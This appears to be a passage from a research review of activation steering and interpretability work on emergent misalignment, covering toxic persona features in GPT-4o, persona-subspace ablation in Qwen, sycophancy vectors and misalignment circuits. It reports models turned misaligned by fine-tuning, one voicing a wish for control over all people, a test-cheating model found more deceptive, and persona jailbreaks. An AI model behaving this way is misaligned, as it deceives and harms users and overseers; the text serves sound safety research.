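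Kutluozen and colleagues tested image models, not language models, and did no steering. They predict that directions that fail their checks will work on familiar data and degrade under new conditions. The model may still use a property that accounts for only a small share of the variance, since later layers can amplify a small component.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, study what determines whether a push along a direction works. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small step along *v*, the change in that probability is approximately

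*σ*(*Jv*) × *σ*(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*)

Here *r* is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, and *Jv* lists how much the step changes the model's raw score for each word. The standard deviations *σ* and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

- Capacity, *σ*(*Jv*), is how much the step changes the model's output at all.
- Responsiveness, *σ*(*r*), depends on how plausible the concept already is. If pirate words have total probability *q*, it equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is 50% but only 0.01 when *q* is 0.01%.
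- Alignment, corr(*r*, *Jv*), is whether the words that gain are the words that express the concept.

The factors multiply, so a good pirate direction may have almost no effect in the middle of a tax form, where "doubloons" is very unlikely to be the next word. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the same direction could suppress its own concept.

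At any point in a text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of those available, and these varied with the context. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than trained probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. A team that wants both a monitor and a steering vector may therefore need two directions. However, these results concern the next few words, and a persona may become apparent only over whole replies.

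### Controls for an intervention

A convincing intervention needs several controls:

- **Random directions of equal size.** Researchers should use many, because single random directions differ widely in their effects, as they did in the study of reasoning modes.
- **Random subspaces of equal rank.** When researchers remove several directions at once, the control should remove as many. But four random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions carry on average only 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or 0.08%, and a fitted subspace usually carries far more. A stricter control removes unrelated directions that the model uses just as heavily.
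- **A range of doses.** An effect that grows steadily with the dose is more convincing than one at a single hand-picked strength. Researchers should express the dose as a fraction of the activation's usual length, which differs between layers and models, and choose the final strength on separate prompts.
- **Coherence checks.** Strong steering produces repetitive or garbled text. If only coherent replies can count as harmful, a broken model looks safe.
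- **Blind judging.** Whoever scores the replies, human or model, should not know which intervention produced them. Researchers should also shuffle steered and unsteered replies together.

### Toxic persona features

Wang et al., a team at OpenAI, used steering to narrow down what changes inside GPT-4o during emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, using pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and searched for the features responsible:

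1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned behaviour.
3. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 5% to 75% of the usual activation size and used the highest that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent.
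4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

Adding any of the ten features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Adding the toxic persona feature, the strongest of the ten, made GPT-4o answer a question about its one wish with "unlimited control over the lives of all people".

The toxic persona was only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satire and affect different behaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a satire feature increased factual errors.

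Another experiment suggests why training activates the toxic persona. When the researchers added the feature to the original model before any fine-tuning, the model predicted the bad-advice datasets better and almost all the good-advice datasets worse. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's error just by making this feature more active, which also produces the other behaviour of a toxic character.

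The increase in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had picked the feature partly for rising in nine of those misaligned models. Three other results are more informative:

- When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad data. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.
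- A GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than in a comparison model. Other tests found that the cheating model was more deceptive.
- The feature's peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that assign a persona from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

Low activation of the feature does not mean that a model is safe. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned and often slightly incoherent answers while the feature was barely active. Wang et al. think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. They also note that their audit was easy because they already knew what behaviour to look for, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief.

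### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Wang et al. found their features by looking at what fine-tuning had changed. In July 2026, Nadaf extracted a persona structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning and then tested whether emergent misalignment depends on that structure.

Nadaf used teacher-forced pairs to collect activation differences between reckless and careful writers in medicine, finance, sport and code. Twelve pairs at 24 layers gave 288 differences per domain. The four directions that best summarised these differences formed that domain's persona subspace.

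To compare two subspaces, Nadaf averaged the squared cosines of the angles between them. If *U* and *V* each contain *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, the overlap is ‖*U*ᵀ*V*‖² / *k*, which is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones of this size. Persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times the random value. However, almost any consistent contrast would exceed the random value, and subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped more, at 0.801.

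To test whether the persona structure is just a style, Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional persona core and compared it with a style core. Their overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The overlap with a similar core for topic was 0.097. Both overlaps are well above the 0.0016 expected by chance, so the persona core does have a stylistic component. The 82% figure also depends on the 12 style contrasts Nadaf chose, and a wider set might cover more of the persona core. The test doesn't rule out the instruction leak either, because the persona descriptions all used the same sentence frame.

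Nadaf then intervened with a subspace computed separately at layers 18, 24 and 30. To remove the subspace, Nadaf replaced each activation *h* with *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *Q* are the subspace's directions. Nadaf did this at every token while training the model on risky financial advice, then stopped before testing. To inject the subspace, Nadaf added its leading direction to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful training. A judge model counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

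| Intervention | Misaligned replies | Same intervention with a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without removal | 27.7% | – |
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removal from an already misaligned model (27.9% before) | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Injection, dose 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Injection, dose 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Injection, dose 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Injection, dose 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

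A dose of 0.30 shifts the activations at each of the three layers by 30% of their usual length. At that dose, 98% of replies were still coherent. At 0.50, fewer than 5% were, and the measured rate of misalignment dropped to about 5%. Without the coherence check, this drop would look as if the model had recovered.

The injection results are strong evidence that the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The behaviour appeared in a model with no misaligned training, the effect grew with the size of the injection, and a random direction of equal size had no effect in this range.

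### Whether the subspace is necessary

The evidence that the subspace is necessary is weaker. Removing the subspace during training stopped the model from becoming broadly misaligned, but it also stopped the model from giving the kind of reckless financial advice it was trained on. The share of in-character replies on financial questions fell from 90.2% to 0%, far more than the limit of 5 percentage points Nadaf had set in advance. If the model never learned to give reckless financial advice, it had no recklessness to generalise to other subjects, so the experiment can't show that this generalisation depends on the subspace.

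Nadaf acknowledges this problem and adds that the narrow measure uses the same alignment score as the broad one, so anything that makes all the replies look more aligned would push both measures to zero. A harmless fine-tune kept its narrow behaviour under the same removal, but the scoring guaranteed that result too.

The subspace may instead support the general ability to portray a bad character, as a related experiment suggests. When Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along a set of directions associated with misalignment, the model's preference for in-character text by a capable bad author fell from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale. With the same restriction on random directions, it was 9.56. It would help to run this test on the model trained with the persona subspace removed, and to measure narrow learning in a way that doesn't depend on alignment, such as how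 much of a user's savings the model recommends putting into a single share.

The random control matched the number of directions but not how heavily the model uses them, and Nadaf drew only one random subspace. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so an already misaligned model doesn't depend entirely on the subspace to express it.

Some checks suggest that removing the persona subspace affects misalignment specifically. Removing only the part perpendicular to the Assistant Axis still gave a misalignment rate of 0.0%. This check matters because the subspace partly overlaps with the axis, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing all of it might have worked by disturbing the assistant in general. Removal also prevented misalignment when Nadaf trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, where the rate was 25.9% without removal.

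All these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, which may be unusual. In Nadaf's coding fine-tunes, insecure code presented as educational produced at least as much misalignment as ordinary insecure code, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. However, when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensates for the constant push. Results from removing a direction therefore do not carry over to steering against it, or vice versa.

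### Persona vectors against sycophancy

Two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still have similar effects on behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared a vector built to control sycophancy with role vectors from the Assistant Axis library, which were not built for that purpose. They computed the targeted vector from about 2,000 questions, each with a sycophantic and an honest answer. In each test, a user stated an opinion on a philosophical question and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched the opinion. The researchers measured the model's preference for the matching answer as a difference in log-probability, and chose the steering strengths mostly on separate questions.

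| Vector | Change in preference, Gemma 2 27B (1.01 before steering) | Change in preference, Qwen 3 32B (3.00 before steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, steering with the three role vectors produced 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Yet no role vector had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the targeted vector. The effect of steering therefore can't identify the one direction that represents sycophancy.

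The random vectors make the Qwen result much weaker evidence. Their effects varied so widely that the effects of the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma. Qwen began with a strong preference for agreeing, so anything that weakened its preferences in general would push the measure towards zero and look like a reduction in sycophancy. Random vectors lowered the measure on average whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which supports this explanation. The measure can also change a lot while few answers change. The Judge vector reduced Qwen's preference by 1.70, but the share of sycophantic answers fell by only 4.4 percentage points from 84%.

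The roles' names did not reliably predict their effects. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from them did. The researchers left these two roles out of the averages, which makes the remaining roles look more consistent than the full set. A developer who moved a role vector from one model to another without checking the sign of its effect could increase sycophancy.

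Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether less agreement meant more factual errors. Qwen steered with Skeptic or Judge responded correctly to all 16 factual claims tested. Scores depended heavily on the grading method. An automatic keyword search had credited the targeted vector with only 9 of 16, but an AI reviewer that read the replies found all 16 correct. The reviewer could see which vector had produced each reply, so the grading wasn't blind.

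### Style in a misalignment direction

Blind grading doesn't help if intervening on the direction changes the tone of a reply and the judge reacts to the tone. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o write like a comic villain, and a judge may rate that tone as misaligned even when the advice is harmless.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, warn that their misalignment direction may encode the content or style of replies. They computed it as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned replies, in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They used the direction only to choose which parts of each model to test, picking the five attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that pushed activations furthest along it. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models.

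They then replaced the outputs of the five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model generated its replies. The share of misaligned replies fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one, with no loss of coherence. When they instead replaced random sets of heads from the same layers, the rates averaged 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6% across ten sets. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but its result doesn't depend on whether the direction also captures style.

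The measured effect of steering still depends on the judge, which may confuse tone with harm. To separate the two, researchers could have another model rewrite every reply, steered and unsteered, in the same neutral voice before the judge scores it. The difference between the two groups should shrink sharply if steering mainly adds a villain's manner, but most of it should remain if steering changes what the model recommends.
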